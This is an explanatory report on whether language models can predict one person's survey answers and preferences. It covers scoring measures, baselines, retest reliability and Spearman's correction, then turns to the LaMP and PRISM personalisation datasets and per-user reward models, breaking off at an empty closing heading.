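# Predicting Individual People's Preferences and Answers with Language Models

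## What does it mean to predict one person's answers, and how is success scored?

Researchers test whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can predict how one real person answers questions, rates things or chooses between options. They give the model information about that person, such as a few facts like age and sex, a long survey record or an interview transcript. Social scientists want such predictions so they can try out experiments before recruiting anyone, and companies want them so they can test ideas on simulated customers. Developers of AI assistants want to predict which of two responses a given user would prefer.

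Researchers often call a model set up this way a digital twin. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) describe a twin as a model built from one person's real responses to answer new questions as that person would. They add that no set of inputs captures a whole person, so a twin can at best be a useful approximation.

The usual set-up is easiest to see in a concrete case. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put 500 questions to 2,058 people in the United States over three survey waves in early 2025, and repeated 88 of the questions in a fourth wave. They then split each person's record into three parts. One part is the persona, the description of the person that goes into the model's prompt; here it contains demographics, personality scales, reasoning tests and economic preferences, all written out as text. Another part contains the person's first answers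 to the 88 questions, which come from experiments on biases in judgement and from a study of whether people would buy 40 products at stated prices. These are the held-out answers. The model never sees them, and they serve only to score its predictions. The last part contains the same person's answers to the same 88 items some weeks later, which give the retest consistency, or how well people agree with themselves. (An item is one question, rating or choice that many people respond to.)

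Researchers have to judge how many of a person's answers to hide from the model. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had them complete a personality test and the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes. When the persona includes these survey answers, the researchers remove the attitude question that the model has to predict. For the personality test, they remove every question on the same trait, because whether someone agrees that they are talkative largely reveals whether they are outgoing.

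### A population's answers and a person's answer

Much of the work on simulated respondents tries to match the answers of groups rather than individuals. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, thousands of short self-descriptions based on real American survey participants. They then compared the resulting "silicon samples" with the human ones, subgroup by subgroup. They wrote that a good match between the two does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual. If 60% of the real rural women in a survey support a policy and 60% of the simulated ones do too, the silicon sample has succeeded, even if it gets many of the individual women's answers wrong.

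Marketing has had the same kind of success. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that turns a model's free-text reactions into ratings. Across 57 surveys on personal-care products, it reproduced people's purchase-intent rankings at about 90% of the reliability that people reach on a retest. This is a good result about products, but nobody could use it to work out which respondent wanted which product.

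*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which predictions for an item can match human answers. The predictions can have the right average, and they can also have the right distribution around it. Individual fidelity further requires that each person's predicted deviation from the item's average answer match that same person's real deviation. If a perfect set of predictions for one item were shuffled among the respondents, the average and distribution would stay the same, but the predictions would no longer track individual people's answers.

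Real models fail in both ways. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 30 people answered an item about disliking change, with a mean of 2.07 on a five-point scale and a standard deviation of 0.83. One model's mean was very close, at 1.99, but it gave almost every simulated person the same answer, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash varied at least as much as the human ones, with a standard deviation of 0.95, but the variation followed a single field of the persona and was almost unrelated to the matching people's answers (correlation −0.10).

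Few studies would detect the second failure. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that apply such predictions. Of these, 35 checked only averages, 11 also checked distributions, and six compared the predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions.

### The scores

Exact match is the share of items on which the prediction and the answer are identical. Park and colleagues use it for the General Social Survey, where most questions offer a fixed set of options. If the person chose "strongly agree", a prediction of "agree" counts as just as wrong as "strongly disagree".

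Range accuracy gives credit for near misses. For one answer it is

accuracy = 1 − |prediction − answer| ÷ (top of the scale − bottom of the scale),

which researchers then average over people and items. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, give the example of a person who answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 while the twin answers 6. The miss is one step out of a possible six, so the accuracy is 0.833. On a yes/no item the formula reduces to exact match, and for that reason Toubia and colleagues could use it for a mixture of binary and numerical questions. But 70% by exact match and 70% by range accuracy are very different achievements, and a reader has to check which of the two a paper means.

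When people choose between two texts, the usual score is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs for which the predictor picks the text the person preferred. The predictor is often a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between AI responses to score how much people will like a response. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts a prediction as correct only if the preferred response gets the strictly higher score. In PRISM, a dataset of feedback on AI responses from 1,500 people in 75 countries, people rate several responses at a time, so the ratings must first be converted into pairs. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes taking every possible pair within a conversational turn (four responses make six pairs) and dropping those whose two ratings differ by less than 10%. Dropping near-ties presumably makes the test easier, so pairwise accuracies from differently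 filtered data are hard to compare.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists rise and fall together, whatever their levels. Predictions can be scored with two kinds of correlation. The correlation across items compares one person's answers to many items with the predictions for those items. It can be high simply because nearly everyone gives high answers to some items. The between-person correlation compares many people's answers to one item with the predictions for those people, so predicting the same answer for everyone cannot raise it.

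Peng and colleagues use the between-person correlation because, they argue, social scientists more often want to know who is more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product. They point out that Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations but computed them across questions for each participant, so the two sets of figures measure different things.

Ahn and colleagues use another score, the de-meaned R², which pools all items but still focuses on individuals. They subtract each item's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions, correlate the remainders across all person-item pairs, and square the result. The score runs from 0 to 1 and excludes differences between the items' average answers.

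Two ratios measure a twin's accuracy relative to the person's own retest. Normalised accuracy divides the twin's accuracy by the person's retest consistency. The share of the gap closed divides the twin's gain over the average answer by the retest's gain over the average answer. In a made-up study where the average answer scores 60%, the twin 70% and the retest 80%, the normalised accuracy is 87.5% and the share of the gap closed is 50%.

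### The baselines

The natural baseline for each of these measures is above zero. Random guessing gets 35% by exact match on Park and colleagues' survey items. By range accuracy, it gets 59% on the held-out tasks of Toubia and colleagues and 63% on the new questions that Peng and colleagues put to the same pool of people. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, a random guess would be off by a third of the scale on average, so it would score 67%. Always guessing the midpoint would score 75%.

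The average-answer baseline predicts the item's mean answer for everyone, or the most common answer if the options are categories. It uses no information about the person. If a twin is only as accurate as this baseline, its accuracy is no evidence that it captures anything specific to the individual. The average must exclude the person's own answer, so Ahn and colleagues divide the participants into five groups and predict each group's answers from the other four.

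Ahn and colleagues report that Jia and colleagues left majority answers out of their comparison because this baseline requires the human answers that the twin is meant to predict, which someone using a twin on a new question would not have. This objection seems right if the baseline is a rival method, but it matters less if the baseline is a check on what the score measures. An older survey can also sometimes supply a substitute. In Park and colleagues' data, the sample's most common answers match 59.3% of responses, and those from the public 2022 survey match 56.3%, on the 132 items that both share.

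Other baselines keep the language model but take away information. A demographics-only baseline gives the model only facts such as age, sex, education and party, and comparing it with a full persona shows what the longer record adds. An empty-persona baseline gives the model the question and nothing about the respondent. Even this can produce a small between-person correlation (0.08 in Peng and colleagues' study), because some respondents saw different versions of a question and the model's answers vary with the version. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) also recommends comparing against the model's own average forecast, which averages the model's predictions over all respondents and gives everyone the result. This keeps the model's general errors and removes everything personal.

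Pairwise accuracy should be judged against a higher baseline than the 50% expected from random guessing. On Ma and colleagues' benchmark, where the pairs are meant to differ only in how well they fit one user, models with no information about the user reach as much as 76%. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a partial overlap between personal tastes and what people like in general. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter set of comparisons on PRISM. It scores a user's held-out choices with a ready-made reward model and with separate models fitted to the whole population, to that user, and to another user picked at random. The last model serves as a control because it is also fitted to a single person, so the gain from personalisation is the amount by which the user's own model outscores it.

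### A worked example

Ana, Ben and Cleo answer two items on a scale from 0 to 100. They answer 80, 90 and 100 on item A, and 10, 20 and 30 on item B. Cleo gives the highest answer on both items, and Ana gives the lowest.

One predictor ignores differences between people and predicts the mean for everyone, 90 on item A and 20 on item B. It gets both of Ben's answers exactly right and misses the other four by 10 points, so its average error is 6.7 points and its range accuracy is 93%. A second predictor gives the three people 60, 70 and 80 on item A and 30, 40 and 50 on item B. Every prediction is off by 20 points, so its range accuracy is 80%, but it puts the people in the right order on both items, with the right distances between them.

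| Score | Item means for everyone | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Range accuracy | 93% | 80% |
| Correlation over all six answers | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Between-person correlation, on each item | 0 | 1 |
| De-meaned R² | 0 | 0.14 |

The pooled correlation of 0.97 comes entirely from item A getting higher answers than item B, even though it looks like near-perfect prediction. The between-person correlation of the item means is undefined because each item's prediction is the same for everyone. Peng and colleagues enter such cases as 0, and the table does the same. Errors in the second predictor's averages lower its de-meaned R², even though it orders people perfectly. Its predictions are 20 points too low on one item and 20 too high on the other, and subtracting the human averages does not remove those errors. Subtracting the predictor's own averages from its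 predictions instead would raise the R² to 1.

With only three people, the rule about leaving out a person's own answer also affects the score. Under that rule, the baseline would predict 95 for Ana on item A, the mean of the other two answers, and its range accuracy would fall from 93% to 90%. It would still comfortably beat the second predictor.

Accuracy measures how close predictions are to people's true answers, while between-person correlation measures how well they tell people apart. In real data, the two can diverge almost as sharply as they do here. On one of Peng and colleagues' outcomes, a rating of how much people felt a lack of control, range accuracy was 0.892 for twins with only demographics and 0.907 for twins with full personas, but between-person correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555. Full personas would therefore be far more useful than demographics alone for finding the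 people who feel least in control, but only slightly better for predicting each person's actual rating.

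## How consistent are people with themselves, and what limit does that set?

People often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, analysed the answers of Americans who took the General Social Survey three times over four years. One question asked whether a woman who became pregnant as a result of rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 gave opposite answers in the first and second surveys. A model that matched everyone's first answer would therefore have got 11% of the second answers wrong.

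Researchers measure this inconsistency with a retest, asking people the same questions again, because a single answer does not show how much of it will last. Suppose someone rates a policy 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rating is 60. The 20-point deviation may come from a settled liking for the policy, that morning's news, or a careless click. A twin that predicts 60 has missed something about the person if the liking is settled, but it could not have predicted a careless click. One person's second answer is only weak evidence of the cause, but when thousands of people answer twice, researchers can estimate how much of the deviations tends to recur.

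### The stable part and the noise

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error in psychology, treats each answer as a sum:

answer = stable part + noise.

The stable part is the average of the answers that the person would give over many independent repetitions. The noise is whatever remains on one occasion. The theory assumes that noise has nothing to do with the stable part, or with the noise on any other occasion. The reliability of an item, ρ, is then the share of the variation between people that is stable:

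ρ = variance of the stable parts ÷ variance of the answers.

Two answers from the same person share only the stable part, so their covariance across people equals the variance of the stable parts. Dividing this covariance by the variance of the answers gives their correlation, which equals ρ. The retest correlation therefore estimates reliability.

The best possible predictor would predict the stable part of each person's answers exactly and miss only the noise. If the retest correlation is ρ, this predictor would explain a share ρ of the variance in people's answers and have a correlation of √ρ with them. A person's own earlier answer is a worse predictor because it contains noise too. Its correlation with the later answer is ρ, so it explains only ρ² of the variance. With ρ = 0.6, the best possible predictor would reach a correlation of 0.77 and explain 60% of the variance, while the earlier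 answer would explain 36%. Averaging two earlier answers would raise the 36% to 45%, and averaging more would bring it closer to 60%.

The items in Twin-2K-500 are close to this example. Ahn and colleagues used answers given about four weeks apart to estimate that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations is stable, so no twin could achieve a de-meaned R² above 61.2%. Of this, 6.4 percentage points come from a general tendency to answer high or low, and 54.8 come from people's stable reactions to particular questions. An earlier answer to the same question recovers only 58% of those reactions. The simple model gives almost the same figure, since reliability without the general tendency is 54.8 ÷ (54.8 + 38.8), or 59%.

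Vision researchers use the same reasoning. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained image models to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures look to people. They used √ρ as the "noise ceiling" on the correlation, and several models reached about 80% of it. But the models predicted the mean of 25 people's ratings for each picture. Averaging removes much of the noise, so the ceiling for one person's rating would be lower.

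Ahn and colleagues' cap assumes that the noise in people's answers is unrelated to the predictions. This could fail if someone answers the persona questions and the held-out questions in the same bad mood. If the mood has passed by a retest weeks later, its effect counts as noise, but a twin could pick it up from the persona and score above the cap. Scoring twins against the retest answers avoids this problem. When Park and colleagues did this for their survey items, the ranking of their persona types did not change.

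### Why retest agreement is not a strict ceiling

Under exact-match scoring, a predictor can score higher than a person's own retest. If someone picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 each time they answer, they give the same answer twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A predictor that always guesses A is right 80% of the time. The person's earlier answer is a worse predictor because it is B a fifth of the time.

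A model can agree with human labellers more than they agree with each other. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) lists many machine-learning papers and lectures that treat agreement between two labellers as the most a model could achieve. Richie and colleagues simulated two labellers who sorted cases into two classes with some randomness, then trained a simple classifier on the labels. On F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, the labellers scored 0.58 against each other, while the classifier scored 0.67 against them. Both labellers followed the same rule, so the result also applies to one person who labels everything twice, a conclusion Richie and colleagues draw explicitly. In further simulations, the labellers were more consistent, disagreed systematically, or used information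 that the classifier lacked. The classifier still scored higher under many of these conditions, but it scored lower when the missing information mattered enough.

The ceiling on exact-match accuracy depends on how likely each person is to give their most common answer. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory in the Style of Collaborative Filtering* (2023) calculates this ceiling for ability tests, using a statistical model that gives each person a probability of getting each question right. The ceiling is very high on tests that are far too easy or far too hard for the people taking them, because the outcome is rarely in doubt, and much lower on tests of suitable difficulty. For opinion questions, the ceiling should likewise be high where most people are sure of their answer and low where many are undecided.

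A single retest cannot show exactly how high this ceiling is. Suppose that 80% of people repeat their answer to a yes/no question. If everyone is equally unsure, each person gives their usual answer with probability 0.89, and a perfect predictor would be right 89% of the time. If instead 60% of people always give the same answer and the other 40% answer at random, retest agreement is still 80%, but no predictor could be right more than 80% of the time. More repetitions would distinguish the two cases. As long as the occasions are independent, the ceiling is never below the retest agreement, so retest agreement is a conservative estimate of it. A twin that scored above the retest agreement would not necessarily mean the study had an error.

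### Two ways of using the retest

Normalised accuracy starts from zero accuracy, while the share of the gap closed starts from the accuracy of the average answer. In the made-up study from the previous section, the twin had a normalised accuracy of 87.5% but closed only 50% of the gap between the average answer and the retest. The average answer scored 60% against the retest's 80%, which is already a normalised accuracy of 75%, so only a result above 75% can show that the twin has learned anything about individuals.

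The difference is larger when people mostly agree. If the average answer scores 90% and the retest 92%, a twin that scores 90% has a normalised accuracy of 98% but has closed none of the gap between the average answer and the retest. A researcher could raise normalised accuracy by choosing questions that nearly everyone answers alike.

The share of the gap closed also has problems, mostly because it divides by the gap. In the example with a two-point gap, a sampling error of one point in the twin's score would move the share by 50 percentage points. The gap can even be negative. If everyone in a sample picks A with probability 0.8, the average-answer baseline scores 80% and the retest 68%. The gap can also be negative on numerical scales scored by squared error. The average answer's expected squared error equals the variance of the answers, while the earlier answer's is 2(1 − ρ) times that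 variance, so the average is a better guess than the person's own earlier answer whenever reliability (ρ) is below 0.5. Moving the earlier answer part of the way towards the average would fix this, but a retest benchmark normally uses the answer unchanged. A share of 100% would not mean perfect prediction, because a prediction can be more accurate than the retest. The share is most informative for large sets of items with a wide gap, and it should appear next to the three scores used to calculate it.

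Papers also measure the gap from different starting points. Park and colleagues report the share of the gap closed for eight distortions in simulated samples, such as too little variety in the answers. They start from a twin that has only demographic facts, while this report starts from the average answer, so their median of 53.5% is not a share of the gap as defined here.

De-meaned R² has a more convenient zero point, because predicting the average answer scores 0. Dividing it by ρ gives the share of the stable variance that the twin explains. Dividing a correlation by √ρ gives a higher number. If ρ is 0.6 and the twin's de-meaned R² is 0.15, the twin explains a quarter of the stable variance, but its correlation is 0.39, half the highest possible.

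### Spearman's correction for unreliability

The psychologist Charles Spearman worked on this problem more than a century ago. In *Correlation Calculated from Faulty Data* (1910), Spearman points out that accidental errors of measurement strongly affect how closely two sets of measurements appear to correspond. The remedy is to divide the observed correlation by the amount of agreement that the noise allows:

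corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the answers × reliability of the predictions).

The reliability of the predictions matters because a language model can answer differently each time it runs. Suppose a twin's predictions correlate 0.5 with people's answers, the answers have a reliability of 0.6, and two runs of the twin correlate 0.9. The corrected correlation is 0.5 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.9), or 0.68, which estimates how strongly the stable part of the predictions correlates with the stable part of the answers. The denominator, 0.73, is the highest correlation that such a noisy twin could reach. Re Depaolini and Hasson adjust their ceiling for noisy image models in this way.

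Whether to correct for the twin's own noise depends on how people will use the twin. If they run it only once, its answers include that noise, so correcting for it would make the twin look better than it is in use. Averaging many runs removes most of the noise, so the correction then hardly matters. Park and colleagues correct for noise in both the participants' and the twins' answers, which raises the correlation for their best-informed prompted twins from 0.64 to 0.74 on attitude questions with ordered options. Correcting only for the participants' noise, using their retest correlation of 0.76, would raise it to about 0.73, so the twins' own noise accounts for very little of the increase.

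Other simulated respondents are much less stable. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) examined common ways of making simulated publics more varied, such as adding backstories or raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. With one open model, the resulting respondents were only 33% to 59% as reliable as real people who answered twice, ten days apart. Much of the added variety was random variation in each simulated person's answers rather than lasting differences between simulated people.

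Spearman's correction works badly when reliability is low. Rouder, Kumar and Haaf (2023), in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize*, simulated laboratory tasks that measure how well people suppress an automatic response. The true correlation between two tasks was 0.80, but the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and about a tenth of them were above 1, which is impossible for a real correlation. Uncorrected correlations can also be far off. In a similar example, noise reduced a true correlation of 0.78 to 0.33. More trials per person would bring the uncorrected correlation closer to the truth, while recruiting more people would only make researchers more confident in the wrong number. For items of low reliability, a corrected correlation therefore needs a margin of error, and a value near 1 is weak evidence of a near-perfect twin.

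### Memory and the interval between tests

All these formulas assume that only the person's stable opinion links the two answers. If people remember what they said and repeat it, the retest makes them look more consistent than they are, and Spearman's correction comes out too small. Rettig, Höhne and Blom (2022), in *Memory Effects*, asked people to recall answers they had given earlier in the same online survey. Recall was best for questions about behaviour and worst for questions about beliefs, and people with extreme answers remembered them better. After four months or more, most people can no longer recall their answers, and Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, conclude that the risk of error from memory is then low.

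The retest intervals in twin studies fall between these two cases, with two weeks for Park and colleagues and about four weeks for Twin-2K-500. Some of the agreement they measure may come from people remembering their earlier answers, and neither of the recall studies shows how much of this to expect after such an interval.

The first survey can also change the opinions themselves. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017) compared people who had been in the General Social Survey panel for different lengths of time and found convincing evidence that taking part once changes later answers to at least some questions. Kiley and Vaisey mention that this may happen because a survey prompts people to form firmer views or look for information. A two-hour interview or a 500-question survey could do the same, and people would then look more consistent at the retest than they were before the study.

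### Real changes of mind

Real changes of opinion lower the human retest correlation, so Bang and colleagues treat it as a lower bound on reliability. Remembering earlier answers raises the correlation, so this is sound only if memory has little effect. That assumption is safer for their two-year General Social Survey retest than for their ten-day retest.

Kiley and Vaisey used the third survey to estimate how much of the inconsistency over long intervals is a real change of mind. If people change their views for good, the second answer should predict the third better than the first does, but if they fluctuate around a settled view, the first and second should predict it equally well. On the abortion question, 147 of the 257 people who had switched kept their new answer in the third survey, compared with about 129 expected if every switch had been temporary or a mistake. The difference of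 about 18 people is less than 1% of the sample.

Most of the 183 items and scales that Kiley and Vaisey tested show a similar pattern. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of them, and no more than 5% of people appeared to change for good on any of the 183. For most of these questions, an answer from two years ago is hardly a better guide to someone's current view than one from four years ago. Lasting changes of mind therefore explain little of why a person's answers differ, even when the answers are two years apart.

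When surveys are two years apart, Kiley and Vaisey's method cannot distinguish a careless click from an opinion that someone sincerely held for six months and then dropped. A twin built from last month's answers might well predict that opinion, so a two-year retest may set too low a limit for predictions over a few weeks.

The subject of a survey question can change while its wording stays the same. The General Social Survey asks about confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, and the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama between the 2008 and 2010 surveys. Kiley and Vaisey measure how well people's first two answers together predict their third, on a scale where 0 means not at all. The figure was 0.10 for people surveyed from 2006 to 2010, whose third answer was about a new president, and 0.65 for those surveyed from 2010 to 2014, when Obama was president throughout.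 A twin whose persona dates from before such a change would probably also predict later answers poorly, and the low retest correlation would be weak evidence about how firmly people held their views of either president.

### Which questions people answer consistently

People answer factual questions more reliably than opinion questions. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, estimated reliability for 293 items from the same panels. It was above 0.85 for 62 items, between 0.70 and 0.85 for another 71, and below 0.70 for the rest, more than half of the total. Objective items, especially those on demography and religion, were the most reliable. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites earlier work by the sociologist Duane Alwin, who found average reliabilities of 0.85 for factual questions and 0.66 to 0.68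 for others.

People also answer some questions more consistently than others. In Kiley and Vaisey's results, people report their party affiliation and views on abortion consistently, but not their priorities for public spending. Combining several related questions into one scale gives a more consistent score, because some of the noise in the individual answers cancels out.

Behavioural tasks can be much noisier than survey questions. Rouder and colleagues cite a study in which people repeated popular laboratory tasks after three weeks, and the retest reliabilities ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. The table shows the simple model's results for these figures.

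| Type of item | Reliability (ρ) | Highest possible correlation (√ρ) | Variance a perfect twin explains (ρ) | Variance an earlier answer explains (ρ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual survey questions | 0.85 | 0.92 | 85% | 72% |
| Other survey questions | 0.67 | 0.82 | 67% | 45% |
| Deviations on Twin-2K-500 items | 0.61 | 0.78 | 61% | 37% |
| Laboratory tasks, most reliable | 0.70 | 0.84 | 70% | 49% |
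| Laboratory tasks, least reliable | 0.20 | 0.45 | 20% | 4% |

A between-person correlation of 0.4 would thus be close to the limit on the least reliable laboratory tasks, but less than half the limit on a factual question. When a study pools many kinds of items, its overall retest figure depends partly on the mix, and a twin's score relative to that figure can hide large differences between kinds of items.

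## Do LaMP and PRISM show that models can learn individual preferences?

Survey researchers can compare a prediction with the average answer because many people answer the same question. Developers who want to personalise an AI assistant usually have data such as emails a person has written or chatbot responses they have rated. These differ from person to person, so there is no average answer to compare with. A study can instead compare the model's results with those it gets without any information about the person. A stricter check is to give the model another person's information, because it can learn what the task looks like from anyone's examples. Results on LaMP and PRISM, two personalisation datasets, look much better on the first check than on the second.

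### What LaMP counts as personal

*LaMP* (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023) contains seven tasks built from existing records. In three, the model chooses from fixed options to predict which of two papers a researcher will cite, which of 15 tags a user of the film site MovieLens will give a film, and how many stars an Amazon customer will give a product, based on the text of their review. In the other four, it writes a headline for a journalist's article, a title for a researcher's abstract, a subject line for an email, or a paraphrase of a tweet in its author's style.

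"Personal" therefore covers research interests, tagging habits and writing style as well as opinions. Only the tags and star ratings are the kind of judgement that surveys collect, and the star rating can mostly be predicted from the text of the review. A small model trained on the task without any of the user's history misses the rating by only about a quarter of a star on average.

Each person has a profile of past inputs and outputs, such as films with the tags that the person gave them. Profiles were often too long for the prompts of 2023 models, so Salemi and colleagues used retrieval. They used the new input as a search query to rank the items in the profile, then put the top few into the prompt with the task. They compared searching by keywords, by meaning and by date with picking items at random. In another version, the model processes 16 retrieved items separately and combines them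 as it writes its answer.

LaMP scores tags and citations by accuracy, and star ratings by average error. It scores written texts with ROUGE, which measures how many words the model's text shares with the real one. The paper points out that these measures ignore the user, so a bland headline that shares words with the real one scores well.

With retrieval, the small trained model improved by a relative 23.5% on average, and larger models without special training improved by 12.2%. The gains varied greatly between tasks, with scores rising by 55% for email subjects and 4% for tweets. *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) later reported an average gain of 15.3% over a model without personalisation, ranging from 1.0% to 33.8%.

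The table shows the small model's results for users it had not seen in training. Two columns allow the stricter check by comparing a random item from anyone's history with a random item from the user's own history.

| Task | Score | No history | Random item, any user | Random item, same user | Best retrieval, same user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Accuracy | 51.8% | 53.9% | 59.8% | 75.4% |
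| Film tags | Accuracy | 46.8% | 44.2% | 49.7% | 64.2% |
| Product stars | Average error (lower is better) | 0.275 | 0.286 | 0.284 | 0.236 |
| News headlines | ROUGE-1 | 0.153 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.186 |
| Paper titles | ROUGE-1 | 0.418 | 0.408 | 0.409 | 0.450 |
| Email subjects | ROUGE-1 | 0.379 | 0.473 | 0.486 | 0.587 |
| Tweets | ROUGE-1 | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.514 | 0.528 |

For citations and film tags, an item from the user's own history improves results by five or six percentage points more than an item from any user's history. On the other five tasks the difference is tiny. For email subjects, a random email from any user produces nearly half of the total gain, presumably because it shows the model what subject lines in that collection look like.

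One random item contains little information about a person, so this comparison understates what a full history could add. The last column probably overstates it, since a tag on a very similar film is informative whoever chose it. LaMP is good evidence that a history makes outputs more accurate, and for citations and tags some of that gain is clearly specific to the person. But people tagged each film and wrote each headline only once, so LaMP has no retest, and nobody can tell how close 64% on film tags is to the highest accuracy possible.

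### LaMP-QA and Personalized RewardBench

*LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025) moved from short texts to long answers to people's questions. Each question comes with a rubric, a short list of aspects that the answer should cover for that person. Adding the person's context improved performance by up to 39%.

For Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues turned 2,830 of these questions into a test for reward models. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that followed the user's rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. The reward model has to rank the first answer higher. Human reviewers gave the first kind of answer about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the user's needs and the second about 1.5.

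Several leading models reach 70% to 75% without any information about the user, and the best reaches 75.9%. One reason is the overlap between personal and general tastes. Another may be that the rubric-following answers are better overall, since Ma and colleagues' reviewers also rated them higher on accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, by roughly 0.3 to 0.7 points. Simple classifiers given only function words, or only features such as length and punctuation, picked the right answer 61% to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues consider that too weak to be a useful shortcut, and paraphrasing every answer changed the accuracy of six reward models by about two points at most. Even so, a model can score well above 50% on this benchmark by picking the answer that is better for anyone.

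When Gemini 3 Flash was given the rubric, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%. The same model had written the answers from those rubrics, so this is mainly evidence that the labels are consistent. It doesn't show how much of a rubric anyone could infer from a user's history. Pasting the history into the prompt made general reward models perform worse. When a separate model first used the history to guess a rubric, they recovered the loss and often did better than they had without the history. Among reward models trained for personalisation, the highest score in any subject area was 70.5% with a profile and 71.2% without one.

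This benchmark tests whether a model can work out what someone asking a question needs, which is a different skill from learning a person's taste from their past choices. Each user contributes only one question, and no user chose between the two answers.

### What PRISM collected

PRISM records people's own ratings of AI responses, so it bears more directly on preferences than LaMP does. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,500 people in late 2023 for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and 1,396 of them then chatted with language models. These participants rated 68,371 responses across 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

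People first completed the survey, in which they gave their demographics, described their values in their own words, and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave, including anything they did not want to see. They also rated how important qualities such as factual accuracy were to them.

Each person then had about six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to the person, and two were about something controversial in the person's community or country. Up to four models answered the opening message. The person rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without displaying the number. The highest-rated model continued the conversation and gave two responses per turn. These responses were more alike than the opening ones, and so were their ratings. Kirk and colleagues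 also told the models to keep responses to 50 words, which mostly removes length as a source of disagreement.

People in PRISM seem to want different things. When American participants saw the most popular model alongside three others, they chose it at most 45% of the time. Rankings also changed with region. One small Llama model fell seven places among participants from Asia. In the survey, nearly everyone wanted factual and helpful responses, but participants' ratings of whether a model should share their values averaged 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 26.

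None of this proves that individuals have stable tastes that a model could learn. Everyone might prefer one model for recipes and another for politics, which would keep the favourite below 50% even though people agreed on each topic. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings depend on the type of conversation. They also vary a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

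### From ratings to a reward model for each user

Converting PRISM's ratings into pairs discards some information, because a win by 90 to 20 counts the same as a win by 60 to 45. Counting pairs also overstates how much we know about someone, since the six pairs from an opening message come from only four ratings.

The standard way to learn from pairs is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y), and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

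P(first response preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. In practice a language model first turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding and written e(x,y). The simplest score is a weighted sum of those numbers:

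r(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀv.

The list of weights, v, is a direction in the space of embeddings, and responses that lie further along it score higher.

A reward model could use a separate v for each user. Eldagla and colleagues use embeddings with 4,096 numbers, so each user would need 4,096 weights. The median PRISM user has at most a couple of dozen pairs, so the weights would fit those pairs perfectly but predict new ones badly.

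The low-rank form solves this by sharing most of the work between users:

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀVw_u.

V is a table with 4,096 rows and K columns, where K is small. The model learns V from everyone's choices, and each column gives any response a score on one scale. The vector w_u contains user u's weight for each scale, so with K = 8, the model has to learn only eight numbers about each person.

Suppose two scales measure directness and warmth. Response A scores 2 for directness and 0 for warmth, and response B scores 0.5 and 2. A user with weights of 1 for directness and 0.2 for warmth gives A a reward of 2.0 and B a reward of 0.9, so the model predicts a 75% chance that this user picks A. For a user with weights of 0.2 and 1, the rewards are 0.4 and 2.1, and the chance of picking A is 15%. Both users share the same scales and differ only in their two weights. In practice, the scales seldom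 have such clear meanings, and many different sets of scales can produce the same predictions.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents meta reward modelling, which uses the same kind of weighted sum but focuses on new users with little data. Everyone begins with the same starting weights. An inner loop adjusts a user's weights in a few small steps, using a few of that user's pairs. An outer loop tests the adjusted weights on the user's other pairs and changes the starting weights and the shared scales so that the next adjustment works better. Users who are hard to predict count for more, so that training does not serve only the majority.

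### How large are the reported gains?

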